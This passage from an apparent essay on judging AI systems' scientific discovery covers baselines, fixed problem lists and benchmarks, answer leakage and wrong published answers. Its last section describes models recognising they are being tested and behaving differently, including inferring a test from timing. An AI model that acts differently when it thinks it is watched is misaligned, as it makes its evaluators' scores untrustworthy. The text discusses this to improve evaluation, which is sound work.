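Forecasters can easily get a baseline from climatology, because next April will probably be about as wet as past Aprils. No comparable table of past frequencies exists for discoveries, though people have tried to make one for mathematics, where it is at least fairly clear when somebody has solved a problem.

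The blogger djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months in 2026. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee proved with internal Claude models on 20 November. djbinder finds no precedent for this in the history of science.

A tally like that is a poor baseline for judging a particular AI system:

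- Famous problems may attract AI companies that want a well-known result, so the rate for them may not carry over to ordinary ones.
- The total combines problems that AI systems solved with problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, so it describes the whole field and not one system.
- Effort isn't in the figures. Mathematicians worked on these problems for decades at their own pace, and companies now spend large amounts of computing on them at once.
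- A tally of solutions needs a list behind it. Unless somebody has written down the open problems beforehand, nobody can say what share of them fell.

Lists that mathematicians drew up long before the current models avoid the last of these weaknesses. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, went through several of them in August:

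| List | Problems | Solved | Solved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, 1900 | 28, counting parts | 12, the last in 1998 | 0 |
| Smale, 1998 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| The Open Problems Project (geometry and computing) | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Green, since 2018 | 101, counting parts | 13 in 2019–2025 | 2 in 2026, one of them half solved |

These lists have a different fault. So few of their problems are solved that a change of pace is hard to see. Until 2025, just under two problems a year were solved on Green's list. In 2026, three had been solved by mid-August, counting one without a reported AI contribution and the one that is only half solved. At the old pace, there would be about a one-in-nine chance of three or more being solved in that time. METR calls the evidence from these lists weak, and that evidence doesn't include the autumn's results.

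The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, enough for proper statistics, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. But the solution dates are unreliable. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and some of those problems had been solved years earlier. METR dated the solutions by the year of the paper that contains them, which Bloom advises against, and found that the pace of solutions had already picked up in 2024. It has no good explanation for that.

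Even a perfect list wouldn't settle which problems to count in the denominator. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in a September 2026 post that anyone can generate unlimited open problems, for example by asking for a very distant digit of pi. Very few are worth solving, because most would teach nobody anything. He also worries that AI systems are using up the fruitful ones faster than mathematicians can replace them. If he is right, the base rate will keep changing with the supply, whereas a climate normally shifts slowly enough for a 30-year average to be useful.

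The best remedy so far for selective reporting is to fix the list of problems and the budget before anyone starts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not", and they describe announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site, aiming for the most interesting and difficult. Each AI system gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time, and must write its proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four systems solved none.

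On another fixed list the rates are ten times higher. *OEIS Open* (2026) covers 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with up to $50 for each. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had settled 9%, a meaningful comparison because the list was the same. The difference between 30% on this list and 3% on the other reflects the problems more than the models, much as percentage correct reflects the climate more than the forecaster.

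Neither list is neutral. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that Bloom's choice is personal. Seven of the 68 problems concern one kind of number set, so a single insight might solve all seven. Some arguments also take a long time to write in Lean, so the scores may be too low. Still, the next system can attempt the same 68 problems under the same rules, and its developers can't leave out the failures.

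### Has the model already seen the answer?

A weather model cannot have been trained on future weather, but an AI assistant's training data may include the answer to a question about a published experiment or theorem. To try to prevent this, SciPredict uses only papers that appeared after a cutoff date.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved, so open problems are less safe than they look. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of Erdős Problem 397, which turned out to be an exercise from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked through 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and autonomously solved four that really were open. People sometimes cite a figure of 13 out of 700, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this isn't a success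 rate, because the 13 include existing solutions the system found in the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open.

Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it should count as a search result. Many cases fall between finding an existing proof and producing a new one. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques, which is how a lot of good mathematics gets done. They give every system an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, so all of them have access to at least that much of the literature.

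Biology has the same grey area. Binimetinib, one of the co-scientist's three successes among approved drugs, had already been tested in a mid-stage trial in patients with relapsed leukaemia, where it did little on its own. The system suggested it for a different group of patients. The cell experiment therefore confirmed a result that a thorough literature search would have made likely, and the system's suggestion should have had to improve on such a search.

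Unpublished results are the surest protection. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but never posted anywhere. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten such problems, and 30 referees judged the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The method resembles CASP's and has similar drawbacks. There were only ten problems, referees have to judge each new system's answers from scratch, and a problem can't be reused once its solution is public.

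Autonomous Science Bench is more exposed to leaked answers because its data come from published papers and the agents can search the web during a trial, although Wen and Liu block the known sources of the answers. They acknowledge that a model may have memorised the measurements. Their check for shortcuts shows that simple rules fail without measurements, but it can't show what a particular language model has memorised.

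### When the published answer is wrong

Some published results fail when another laboratory repeats the experiment. A model that predicts what nature does will then lose points for being right.

Suppose the published answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of the models' errors. A model that gives the true answer 90% of the time will agree with the published answer 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. One that gives the true answer 70% of the time will agree 62% of the time. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and by the calculation at the start of this section, the number of questions needed to detect it rises from 59 per model to 233.

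Worse, errors in the published literature may be correlated with the models' own errors. Journals prefer striking positive results, and a model trained on journal articles may have learned that bias. Scoring it against more journal articles would reward the bias, just as scoring a weather model against ERA5 rewards it for having learned ERA5's quirks.

Repeating experiments deals with both problems, and repeating a random sample is enough to estimate how often the record is wrong. Verifiers can also choose data that already include repeats. Wen and Liu accept a dataset only if it includes replicate measurements that make the results reliable. SciPredict's tolerance ranges for numerical answers allow for measurement error, but they don't help if the whole effect was a fluke.

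### Does the model know that it is in a test?

A physics-based weather model runs the same code whether or not anyone will score the forecast. But language models can behave differently when they notice signs of a test, and developers report in recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, that some of their models do recognise tests. A scientific assistant might check its work more carefully in a test than on a routine request, or it might recognise a famous dataset and answer from memory.

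Hiding a test from an AI agent is difficult. In Autonomous Science Bench, the agent uses the same commands whether its measurements come from old records, a computer model or, eventually, a physical laboratory, and it isn't told which. But old records come back immediately, while growing cells in a laboratory takes time, so the agent could work out from the timing alone that nobody is running an experiment.

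Weather services avoid the problem by scoring the forecasts they issue to the public. A laboratory could likewise record every prediction an assistant makes in ordinary work before the experiment runs, and score them all later. The model would have no separate test to recognise, and the score would measure its behaviour on the questions the laboratory's chemists and biologists actually ask.
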